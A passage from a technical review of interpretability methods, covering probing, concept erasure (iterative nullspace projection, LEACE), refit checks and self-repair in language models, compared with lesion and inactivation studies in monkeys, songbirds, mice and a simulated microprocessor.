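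The probe and the hook have to work on the same vector, which is easy to get wrong. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example from Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. A Mamba block returns its own update and the old residual stream separately. A researcher who records only the old stream is one block behind, and the recorded vector differs from the true one by about 31 per cent in the middle of the network and more than 90 per cent at either end. The mistake produces no error message, and the ablation then deletes a direction from a vector that the probe was not fitted on.

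### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned deletion into a general test of whether a model uses a property. They applied it to grammatical properties in BERT, an early Google transformer that predicts words from the rest of the sentence. They deleted one property at a time from the final layer and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word.

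For the deletion they used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to strip information such as gender from a model's activations. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no new classifier beats always guessing the most common label.

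One round is rarely enough, because many directions partly predict the same property. The completed procedure guarantees only that a linear classifier can no longer predict the property on the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors was still 85 per cent accurate.

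Each round deletes at least one direction, and removing a property with many categories can require deleting hundreds. Deleting that many would harm BERT whatever they represented, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. This matched random control is now standard in such experiments. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly, an easy task because its input included the words themselves.

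| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could detect whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, yet deleting this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. BERT's final layer therefore held decodable information that the model did not use to predict words, though earlier layers may still have used it. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much deletion harmed word prediction.

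The result for grammatical role is much less informative, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors at random was almost as destructive as deleting the 738 chosen ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties they tried. For the 45 parts of speech, targeted deletion reduced word accuracy from 94 to 15 per cent, but random deletion reduced it to 5 per cent, so the drop from targeted deletion is not strong evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information.

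Elazar and colleagues also checked whether deletion had damaged properties other than the target. They attached the correct label to each edited vector and retrained the layers that came after it. Word accuracy returned to 93 per cent for the 45 parts of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical role, so deleting grammatical role had destroyed something besides the labels. The check is hard to interpret when accuracy does return, because the retrained layers may have learned to use the label in a way that the original model did not.

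### Closed-form linear erasure

The large lesions turned out to be unnecessary. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear classifiers cannot detect a property if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. A classifier detects a property, in this sense, if it achieves a lower expected loss than one that ignores its input. The result holds for any convex loss, which covers the usual ways of training a probe. Making the class averages equal is therefore enough to erase a property.

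Their method, LEACE, does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations, and it needs no iteration. For a property with two classes, such as pass and fail, the general formula reduces to

h' = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. As in the simple projection, h' is h minus a multiple of one direction. The covariance matrix adjusts the amount for correlations between coordinates. If the activations have an average of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations, the formula becomes h' = h − (h·w)w with w pointing along d, a special case that *MidSteer* (2026) works out for steering directions.

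The plain projection also equalises the two averages if w points along d, the difference between them, though it may disturb the activations more than LEACE does. Deleting this single direction can therefore erase a two-class property from the data used to compute d. A trained classifier usually has a different direction because it gives less weight to noisy coordinates, and deleting that direction leaves part of the difference between the averages in place.

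For 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT, while twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360. Removing fewer dimensions makes the random control far more informative. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that erasing information about 45 parts of speech with LEACE lowered BERT's word accuracy from 94 to 71 per cent, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 94. The drop is much smaller than the one from iterative projection, but it is specific to part of speech.

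The estimated effect still depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B, which raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no visible effect. An older method that also equalises the averages, but doesn't allow for correlations, raised the error to 3.24 bits. They attribute the difference to the older method doing more damage to other information. If they had tried only that method, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

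Parts of a transformer can still detect a property when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose the passing programs have the values 1, 1 and −2 along some direction, and the failing ones have −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression gives all six programs the same score. But a neuron that switches on above zero could apply the rule "positive means pass", which is right for four of the six.

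### The refit check

Deleting only a probe's direction may not remove the information that the probe decodes. Jiang shows that the model's performance after such a deletion therefore does not establish whether the model needed the information. Many studies nevertheless skip erasure, delete only this direction, and conclude that the model needed the information if performance drops and did not need it otherwise. Researchers can check whether the information is gone by training a fresh probe on the edited activations.

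Jiang trained small networks on three tasks that have an exact answer at every step. In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S3, it tracks which of six possible orders three objects are in as they swap places. In Dyck, it reads brackets and outputs how deeply they are nested. Jiang used five architectures, a transformer and four kinds of recurrent network, including Mamba. Each was trained four times per task, for a total of 60 networks. Each network had four layers and represented each position with 128 numbers.

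Jiang deleted the single direction that a probe used to read the answer, then trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. For Mamba on Parity, accuracy in the last layer was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after. For the transformer on Dyck, it was 1.000 both times.

Jiang explains this with a vector of two numbers. Let y be the answer, 0 or 1, and let the activations store it twice, so that h = (y, y). The probe happens to read the first number, and its direction is (1, 0). Deleting that direction gives h' = (0, y). The old probe now gives every input the same score, but a fresh probe reads y perfectly from the second number. What happens to the model depends on which number its later layers read:

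| Later layers read | Model's answers after the deletion | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | Collapse to guessing | Perfect |
| The second number | Stay correct | Perfect |

The information is equally available in both cases. The collapse shows that the later layers depended on the deleted copy of y, and the lack of an effect shows only that they didn't. Neither result shows whether the model needs y. The difference between the class averages in this example points along (1, 1). Deleting that direction instead turns every h into (0, 0), which leaves no information about y for a fresh probe or the later layers to use.

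Jiang observed both patterns in trained networks. On Dyck, deleting the probe's direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by almost a third, though a newly trained probe could still decode nesting depth as well as before. On Parity and S3, the same operation reduced accuracy by between 0 and 4.9 per cent. A researcher who ran only this test would have concluded that networks trained to report parity barely use their representation of it.

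### Erasing the whole subspace

Jiang then ran iterative nullspace projection inside the same networks, deleting up to 100 of the 128 directions, and measured the relative loss, the share of above-chance accuracy that the deletion destroyed:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A network whose accuracy on Parity falls from 100 to 55 per cent, where chance is 50, has a relative loss of 0.9. On Parity and S3, the losses were now between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random subspaces of the same size caused losses of at most 0.039. Most of the networks' performance on these tasks now appeared to depend on representations that had looked irrelevant when only a single direction was deleted.

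The size of this reversal is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. The main text reports single-direction losses on Parity below 5 per cent, but an appendix reports averages of 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer. The losses from subspace erasure were larger than both sets of figures, so the direction of the change is clear.

The erasure was often incomplete, as some of Jiang's own refit checks show:

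| Task and network | Fresh probe after erasure | Chance | Relative loss | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| S3, Mamba-2 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Dyck, transformer | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The two Mamba-2 results are the clearest, because the information was nearly gone, the network failed, and random deletion did almost nothing. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, failed just as badly, although a newly trained probe could still decode parity 86 per cent of the time. By Jiang's own argument, that failure shows that the network relied on a particular format, but it doesn't show what would happen without the information. On Dyck, deleting 100 directions was too much for a fair comparison. When Jiang deleted only 32, the transformer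 lost 0.83, compared with 0.04 for the random control.

There is also reason to expect large losses on Parity and S3, because Jiang erased the answer from the last layer in eight of the ten combinations. The output layer computes its scores as weighted sums, so it is nearly a linear probe for the same answer. If no linear probe can decode the answer there, the network usually cannot output it. A correctness signal in a code model is a harder case, because the model's output is a program and many computations could lie between the signal and the next token.

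In one of the four Mamba runs on Parity, 23 deletions brought a fresh probe down to 0.514, practically chance, but the network's accuracy did not change. All the information for its answer had to pass through the edited layer, so the activations must still have contained parity in a form that the linear probe missed. This is the only network in which erasure succeeded by the probe's standard without reducing the network's accuracy. Unchanged accuracy therefore does not prove that a model doesn't need the information, even after a successful refit check.

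Information was harder to erase from larger models. Jiang fine-tuned the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, both with 768 numbers per position, and deleted up to 256 directions. Decoding fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On Parity, the relative losses were 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, against 0.02 and 0.01 for random subspaces. The losses varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. Jiang treats them as a lower bound on the loss from complete erasure. On Dyck, deleting a random subspace caused a relative loss of 0.42 in Pythia.

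Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at each layer of the pretrained models in turn. On Dyck, the layer where the probe worked best was never the layer where the deletion did the most harm. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, 23, but deleting its direction there lowered performance by less than 1 per cent, compared with 46 per cent at layer 19. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, and the deletion did the most harm at layer 7. The two layers coincided in Pythia on the other two tasks, but they differ often enough that a researcher who ablates only the layer where the probe is most accurate could easily miss an effect. However, each deletion removed only a single direction, and the results show where the network is fragile, which may not be where it needs the information.

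### Language information that survives its ablation

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in much larger models. Other researchers had tried to improve mathematical reasoning by suppressing the part of the activations that reflects the language of the question. Punglia and colleagues tested whether this removes the information about language. They took mathematics problems translated into eleven languages, averaged the activations for each language, and found the ten-dimensional subspace in which the averages differ. They then deleted this subspace from the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

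In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained before the deletion identified the language with 100 per cent accuracy on intact activations and 36 per cent on edited ones. A probe trained on the edited activations was also 100 per cent accurate. Across all four models and every setting tested, including deletions of up to 100 directions, the retrained probes' accuracy never fell below 99.7 per cent.

This is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE, because an eraser's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it. Punglia and colleagues found the subspace spanned by the language averages using competition mathematics problems, and deleting it would make the averages equal on those problems. They tested the probes on grade-school problems, where the averages differed in other directions too. For a code model, this means repeating the refit check on the programming tasks used to measure the ablation's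 effect.

Their controls show that random directions are a weak baseline. Deleting ten random directions had no effect on the original probe. Deleting the ten directions in which the activations varied most, chosen without any information about language, lowered its accuracy to 36 per cent, the same as deleting the language subspace did. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions carry very little of the variation, so deleting them changes the activations very little. Jiang therefore also deleted random directions that carried about as much variance as the probe's direction, which lowered performance by at most 0.4 per cent. The probe's direction can itself carry little variance. In Mamba-130M on Parity, it carried no more than a random direction, so deleting it barely changed the activations and the lack of an effect was uninformative.

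Editing the language subspace did change what Qwen2.5 wrote. In one setting, weakening the subspace in the middle layers and strengthening it in later ones raised the share of correct answers from 62.8 to 65.8 per cent, but reduced the share of answers in the language of the question from 99.8 to 80.6 per cent. Punglia and colleagues got gains of similar size without editing the activations, by putting the worked examples in the prompt into English or Chinese. The higher accuracy therefore gives little support to the idea that the model reasons better without language information. Partial deletion also doesn't remove any information, because it only shrinks the activations along some directions, and a probe can undo that by using larger weights.

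### Completeness and selectivity

An ideal ablation would remove all of the target information and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby and colleagues score how well an ablation meets each of these requirements. They train separate validation probes on data not used to design the ablation, and apply these probes before and after it.

Completeness measures whether the target has gone. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should give each of the k possible values the same probability. If P is the distribution it actually gives and U is the uniform one, then

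completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(P, U)

where δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Selectivity measures whether some other property has stayed the same:

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q_after, Q_before)/m

where the Q's are the validation probe's distributions for that property and m is the largest distance possible from Q_before. Suppose that after an attempt to remove correctness, the probe still says "pass" with probability 0.8. The distance from an even split is 0.3, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the same edit moves a probe for "easy task" from 0.9 to 0.6, the distance is again 0.3, m is 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which the paper calls reliability, is 0.5.

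Canby and colleagues scored several methods on BERT's final layer. The methods had to target whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural without changing the grammatical number of another noun close to the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys".

| Method | What it does to the target | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
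| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches it, with a linear edit | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches it, with a nonlinear edit | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Stronger settings generally made an edit more complete and less selective. Switching the encoded number from singular to plural was far more reliable than removing it, even though AlterRep, which switches it, uses the same classifiers as iterative nullspace projection, which removes it. Canby and colleagues favour the explanation that the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so removal produces activations unlike any that the validation probe or the model has processed. Interchange interventions avoid this by copying activations from a real input. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model, and reports perfect completeness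 for its own editing method.

Measuring completeness doesn't replace the refit check, because the validation probes are trained on unedited activations and stay fixed. A fixed probe can fail while the information remains, as the original language probe did in Qwen2.5. It can also keep making confident predictions after the target information is gone, because the edited activations differ from those it was trained on. The refit check addresses both problems but doesn't measure selectivity, so an experimenter also needs a test for that.

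### Correlated information and nonlinear traces

Selectivity is especially hard when the target is correlated with something else the model needs. Suppose that 80 per cent of passing programs and 20 per cent of failing ones come from easy tasks. Suppose also that one direction in the activations records only difficulty, with 1 for easy and 0 for hard. The average along this direction is then 0.8 for passing programs and 0.2 for failing ones, and linear erasure of correctness has to make these averages equal. It can give every program the same value along the direction, but this also destroys the model's record of difficulty. Or it can keep the gap between easy and hard tasks and lower the values of passing programs by 0.6 relative to failing ones. The overall averages then match, but within the easy tasks, passing programs now have lower values than failing ones, so the shift separates the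 two groups.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this dilemma is general. When two properties are associated, linearly erasing one across a whole dataset must either remove the linear signal for the other or leave the erased property readable within groups that share the same value of the other. The paper demonstrates this on chest X-rays, where 88 per cent of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. After LEACE had erased the tube from a model's image vectors, classifiers could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis.

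Their remedy is to equalise the averages within each group. Ravfogel and colleagues used a similar idea in iterative nullspace projection, training each round's classifier on examples from a single group. For code, the natural group is the programming task, as in within-problem AUROC. Without this step, a fall in pass@1 after erasing "correctness" could mean that the erasure had removed information about the task's difficulty.

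No known method removes every nonlinear trace of a property. Belrose and colleagues suspect that the problem is intractable in general, since a network could store a property in encrypted form. Researchers have built erasers that block particular kinds of nonlinear classifier, but Jiang notes that blocking one kind did not protect against another. A nonlinear probe trained on the edited activations can reveal some of the remaining information, but some may remain even if the probe finds none.

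Later layers may also turn a nonlinear trace back into a linear one. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A linear probe refit after the edit can therefore score at chance at the edited layer and near its old accuracy a few layers later. Belrose and colleagues handle this by erasing at every layer in order, computing each eraser from activations that the earlier erasers have changed. If they computed all the erasers from the intact model, the later ones would not fit these changed activations.

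## Limits of lesion evidence in brains and in language models

Even a complete and selective deletion can mislead. The rest of the brain or model may compensate for the missing part, or it may fail for reasons that have little to do with the information the part carried. Neuroscientists have long known about these problems, and most of them also occur in language models, though often for different reasons.

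### Redundant pathways

Monkeys look around by making saccades, quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. Two areas can trigger saccades, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain, and each has its own connection to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements* (Schiller, True and Conway, 1979) found that removing either area alone produced only subtle deficits, but monkeys lost control of their saccades when both were removed. MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes one of the tests, in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board. Monkeys that had lost both areas still picked out and ate the pieces but almost never moved their eyes to them.

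A researcher who removed only the frontal eye field, or only the superior colliculus, could have concluded that the removed area hardly matters for eye movements. The size of the deficit also depends on the test. Schiller and Chou (1998), in *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, trained monkeys to look at two or more targets that appeared at different times. On this harder task, losing the frontal eye field alone caused large, long-lasting deficits.

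The two pathways are not fully independent in an intact brain. In *Methods matter*, Bell and Bultitude (2018) review an experiment in which researchers silenced the superior colliculus with a local anaesthetic and then stimulated the frontal eye field. The stimulation triggered saccades only about half the time, and the eyes landed in unusually variable places. It should have triggered saccades as usual if the frontal eye field had an independent route to the eyes. Peel found that silencing the frontal eye field lowers activity in the superior colliculus, so the frontal eye field probably works partly through the colliculus. Bell and Bultitude conclude that one area can replace the other only after the brain has had time to reorganise.

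Language models have redundant parts too. A transformer layer's attention mechanism consists of parallel units called heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated passage. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7 per cent of their benefit in GPT-2-medium and 3.6 per cent in GPT-2-large. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating the whole community of 443 heads around the induction heads removed 97.1 per cent of the benefit, while ablating 443 other heads removed 2.9 per cent.

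In four models, the five heads did matter on their own. There, the loss from ablating the five and the loss from ablating the rest of the community added up to well over the loss from ablating them all. Redundant copies cannot produce this pattern, but successive steps of one computation can, as an idealised case shows:

| Arrangement of A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
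|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, either of which is enough | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two steps, both of which are necessary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A does all the work, B does nothing | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Deleting only component B can't show whether B is a spare copy of component A or does nothing. Deleting both components can't show this either, unless the experimenter also deletes A alone and compares the results.

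### Compensation and self-repair

Animals often recover from lesions because their brains change. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, an area that controls song in adult songbirds. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days and then recovered a song very similar to the original. Some of the activity in HVC never returned to normal, so the birds seem to have produced it in a somewhat different way. Monkeys compensated for a silenced LIP much faster, within a few hundred trials.

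A language model cannot recover like this during an ablation experiment, because its weights stay fixed. But its later layers compute their updates from the output of earlier layers, so an ablation that changes their input also changes their output. When that change offsets some of the damage, researchers call it self-repair. A 2023 paper named one form of it the Hydra effect.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and they tracked the margin, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Retrieval heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the name that the model is about to predict. After ablating retrieval heads, Gupta and colleagues split the result into parts that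 add up exactly:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, and the harm is how far the margin actually falls. Release is how much less the copy-suppression heads suppress after the ablation, backup is the net change in all the other components, and normalisation is a small effect of the final rescaling. When ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the model made up 0.97 of the lost points, of which 0.32 came from release and 0.51 from backup.

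In a second run, they ablated the same heads but prevented the repair by holding the compensating heads at their outputs from the intact model.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Harm after ordinary ablation | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Harm with backup heads held fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Harm with backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The retrieval heads in the smaller model seem useless or even slightly harmful in the ordinary ablation alone. When the compensating heads are held in their unablated state, nearly the whole deficit reaches the output. Neuroscientists have no comparable way to hold the rest of a brain in the state it would have been in without the lesion.

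The larger model repaired much less of the damage. Two models of intermediate size, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, compensated for about 46 and 32 per cent of the deficit respectively. Di Cicco's Qwen3-4B is between them in size but belongs to a different family, and the experiment covers only one kind of sentence. A null result from a small model is therefore especially suspect, but one from a larger model can also mislead.

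The term "self-repair" suggests that some components detect the damage and step in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts do nothing new. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at −1 it has its activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. Between −1 and 1, the contribution E of a later component to the correct answer roughly follows a straight line:

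E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, so it works against the correct answer. It contributes 0.5 at λ = 0 and 1.5 at λ = −1. The component follows the same rule at every λ, even though it looks like a reserve that switches on after damage. Ahmad and colleagues found slopes reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 later components, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

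This explains how a model with fixed weights can compensate immediately. It also means that an ablation measures the combined effect of losing a signal and releasing whatever was opposing it. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of opposing components in a whole model could be quite different.

The effect of an ablation can also fade in later layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated heads in Pythia-410M that seemed to help with ambiguous words. The damage was clearest in the first twelve layers. By the final layers, it was indistinguishable from the effect of ablating comparison heads, except at one early stage of training. A researcher who measures only the output would miss the earlier effect, but measuring only the next layer could lead them to overstate its importance for the output.

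### Remote effects

A lesion can also make a part look more important than it is. In the zebra finch, an area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compares destroying Nif with silencing it using the drug muscimol. Two days after losing Nif, birds began singing again, and their songs were close to normal. After muscimol silenced Nif, birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were as formless as those of young birds or of adults without an HVC. Muscimol injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug injected into Nif had probably not leaked into HVC.

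To find out what happened in the missing two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped immediately and recovered over several hours. Its activity during song was also abnormal at first, but both the activity and the song recovered within three days, and the birds didn't need to practice. The likely explanation is that HVC can produce the song without information from Nif, but the sudden loss of excitation left many of its neurons too far below their firing threshold until they adjusted their sensitivity.

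Disturbing Nif's input to HVC does not always disrupt the song. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond flashes of light on Nif's terminals in HVC left the songs of four birds unchanged. The effect may depend on the duration or type of disturbance.

An ablation can disturb later layers in much the same way by giving them input that they never normally receive. Ahmad and colleagues derive a formula for how far. If an ablation sets a neuron to the value v, the resulting signal strength is

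λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two matching statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Suppose the neuron is at 6 for a true statement and 2 for the false one, so that m is 4. The usual way to ablate a neuron is to set it to zero. For the true statement, λ is then 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, twice as far as swapping in the false statement's activation would go. For the false statement, λ is +2, which doubles the original signal. Zero no longer distinguishes the two statements, but the later layers receive a stronger "false" signal than either statement normally produces.

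Setting the neuron to its average over many prompts avoids much of this problem. The average can still be far from the midpoint of a particular pair, though it usually lies within the neuron's normal range. Copying a value from another prompt also keeps the neuron within its range, but that value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the residual stream.

Waiting, the remedy in songbirds, will not separate a remote disturbance from the loss of information in a language model, because the model has no process that readjusts its later layers. Researchers can instead cut a single connection. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads, while every other component still received it. Backup heads that had contributed more after the full ablation barely changed this time, which suggests that their earlier response depended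 on changes that reached them through other components.

### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues call a brain area instructive if it supplies information or computation that a behaviour needs and that is not available elsewhere. They call an area permissive if the behaviour fails when the area is suddenly silenced, even though the area contributes nothing essential to the behaviour's content. A radio's power cable is permissive, because the music stops without it but the cable does not carry the music. Nif is permissive for the adult song.

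Whether a brain area's role is permissive has to be judged separately for each behaviour. Otchy and colleagues also trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex ruined the timing, but rats tested several days after losing the motor cortex could still perform the task, so its role in this skill also appears to be permissive. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) reports that rats without a motor cortex crossed an obstacle course as well as intact rats on repeated trials, but were clearly impaired when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed. A test with only familiar trials would have missed the motor cortex's contribution.

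Recovery after a lesion doesn't prove that the lost area was permissive, because, as *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) points out, other circuits may take over an instructive role. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Mice licked a spout when they saw a faint striped pattern, and the researchers could silence the primary visual cortex (V1) by shining light on it.

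1. With the light on in a third of trials, the mice needed much higher contrast to detect the pattern.
2. With the light on throughout every session for six days, they recovered most of their sensitivity by the first full day.
3. With the light again on in only a third of trials, the deficit returned on the first day.

If V1's only role had been to keep another area active, and that area had adjusted to the loss of V1, the mice should have coped in the third stage. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice rely on V1 by default and use another source of information when V1 stays silent for long enough. The light reduced V1's firing by about 76 per cent, so the remaining activity may have helped the mice in the second stage.

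Directions in a language model can be permissive too. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before a layer uses it. Suppose the stream held only two numbers, the first always 10 and the second varying around 1. Rescaling (10, 1) to a root-mean-square size of 1 turns the second number into 0.14. If an ablation sets the first number to zero before the rescaling, the second becomes 1.41, ten times as large. Deleting the first number changes the strength of everything else in the stream, even though that number carried no information about the prompt.

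Replacing a direction's value with its average avoids this problem, because it removes only the variation and keeps the constant part. LEACE also leaves the average activation vector unchanged, whereas plain projection deletes the constant part too. If performance drops after plain projection but not after replacement with the average, the direction probably had a permissive role.

General damage is another warning sign, because it lowers performance on almost any task. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that ablating a community of heads in one model eliminated the benefit of repetition but also raised the prediction error on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. If that is an average per token, the model gave the correct next token about 1/120 of its former probability.

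### Double dissociation

A lesion may harm one task and spare another only because the harmed task is harder. If judging a program takes 60 per cent of a model's general capacity and writing one takes 30 per cent, an ablation that destroys half the capacity will ruin judging and leave writing intact, even though it removed nothing specific to judging.

A second lesion with the opposite effect rules this out. If both tasks drew on a single capacity and writing needed less of it, any lesion that harmed writing would also harm judging. Slonina and colleagues report such a pair of effects in the auditory cortex of carnivores. Cooling the anterior auditory field severely impaired discrimination of modulated sounds but not the ability to locate sounds. Cooling the posterior auditory field had the reverse effect, so neither task can simply be a harder version of the other.

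The tasks still have to measure what the researcher thinks they measure. In an example from Slonina and colleagues, losing the auditory cortex severely impairs an animal's ability to tell rising tones from falling ones when both cover the same frequencies. The deficit is mild when the ranges overlap only partly, because the animal can use the first or last frequency without working out the direction.

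*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports double dissociations in language models. The study covered 46 tasks and six models, and identified the 0.1 per cent of neurons most important for each task. Ablating one task's neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. Ablating the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the models' reasoning mostly unchanged, whereas ablating the neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

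Other results are less clear. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. For each task, it identified sets of attention heads whose removal made the models' answers resemble those of people with a particular form of aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Only one of the 18 lesions compared produced the intended impairment on both tasks. A researcher who had used only one task might have concluded that the heads serve a general language function.

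Whether two mechanisms look separate can also depend on the measure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the circuits for grammatical tasks with those for tasks that need knowledge or reasoning. The two groups looked separate when the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, but not when they counted shared components, because the circuits for different grammatical tasks did not overlap especially strongly either.

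### Lesions of a microprocessor

Double dissociations can also arise in a system that has no separate part for either task. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, and a simulation reproduces each of its roughly 3,500 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

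Jonas and Kording lesioned one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on. They then started each game and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 |
| Stopped two games | 200 |
| Stopped one game | 186 |
| No effect | 1,565 |

The chip's transistors make up simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and all programs use the same circuits in different ways. No transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong. Yet if disabling one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling another stopped only Space Invaders, the results would form a perfect double dissociation. For example, a transistor might matter only when an addition carries a digit into a certain column. Disabling it would stop a game that needs such an addition before the first frame and spare a game that doesn't.

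A double dissociation therefore shows that two tasks depend on partly different components, but not that the components specialise in those tasks. Testing more tasks can help. Jonas and Kording did not expect a transistor's effect on one game to generalise to other games, whereas the effects of the lesions in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* carried over to other tasks in the same domain. This is stronger evidence for specialised neurons than a single pair of tasks could give, though the tasks in a domain may also share some simpler operation.

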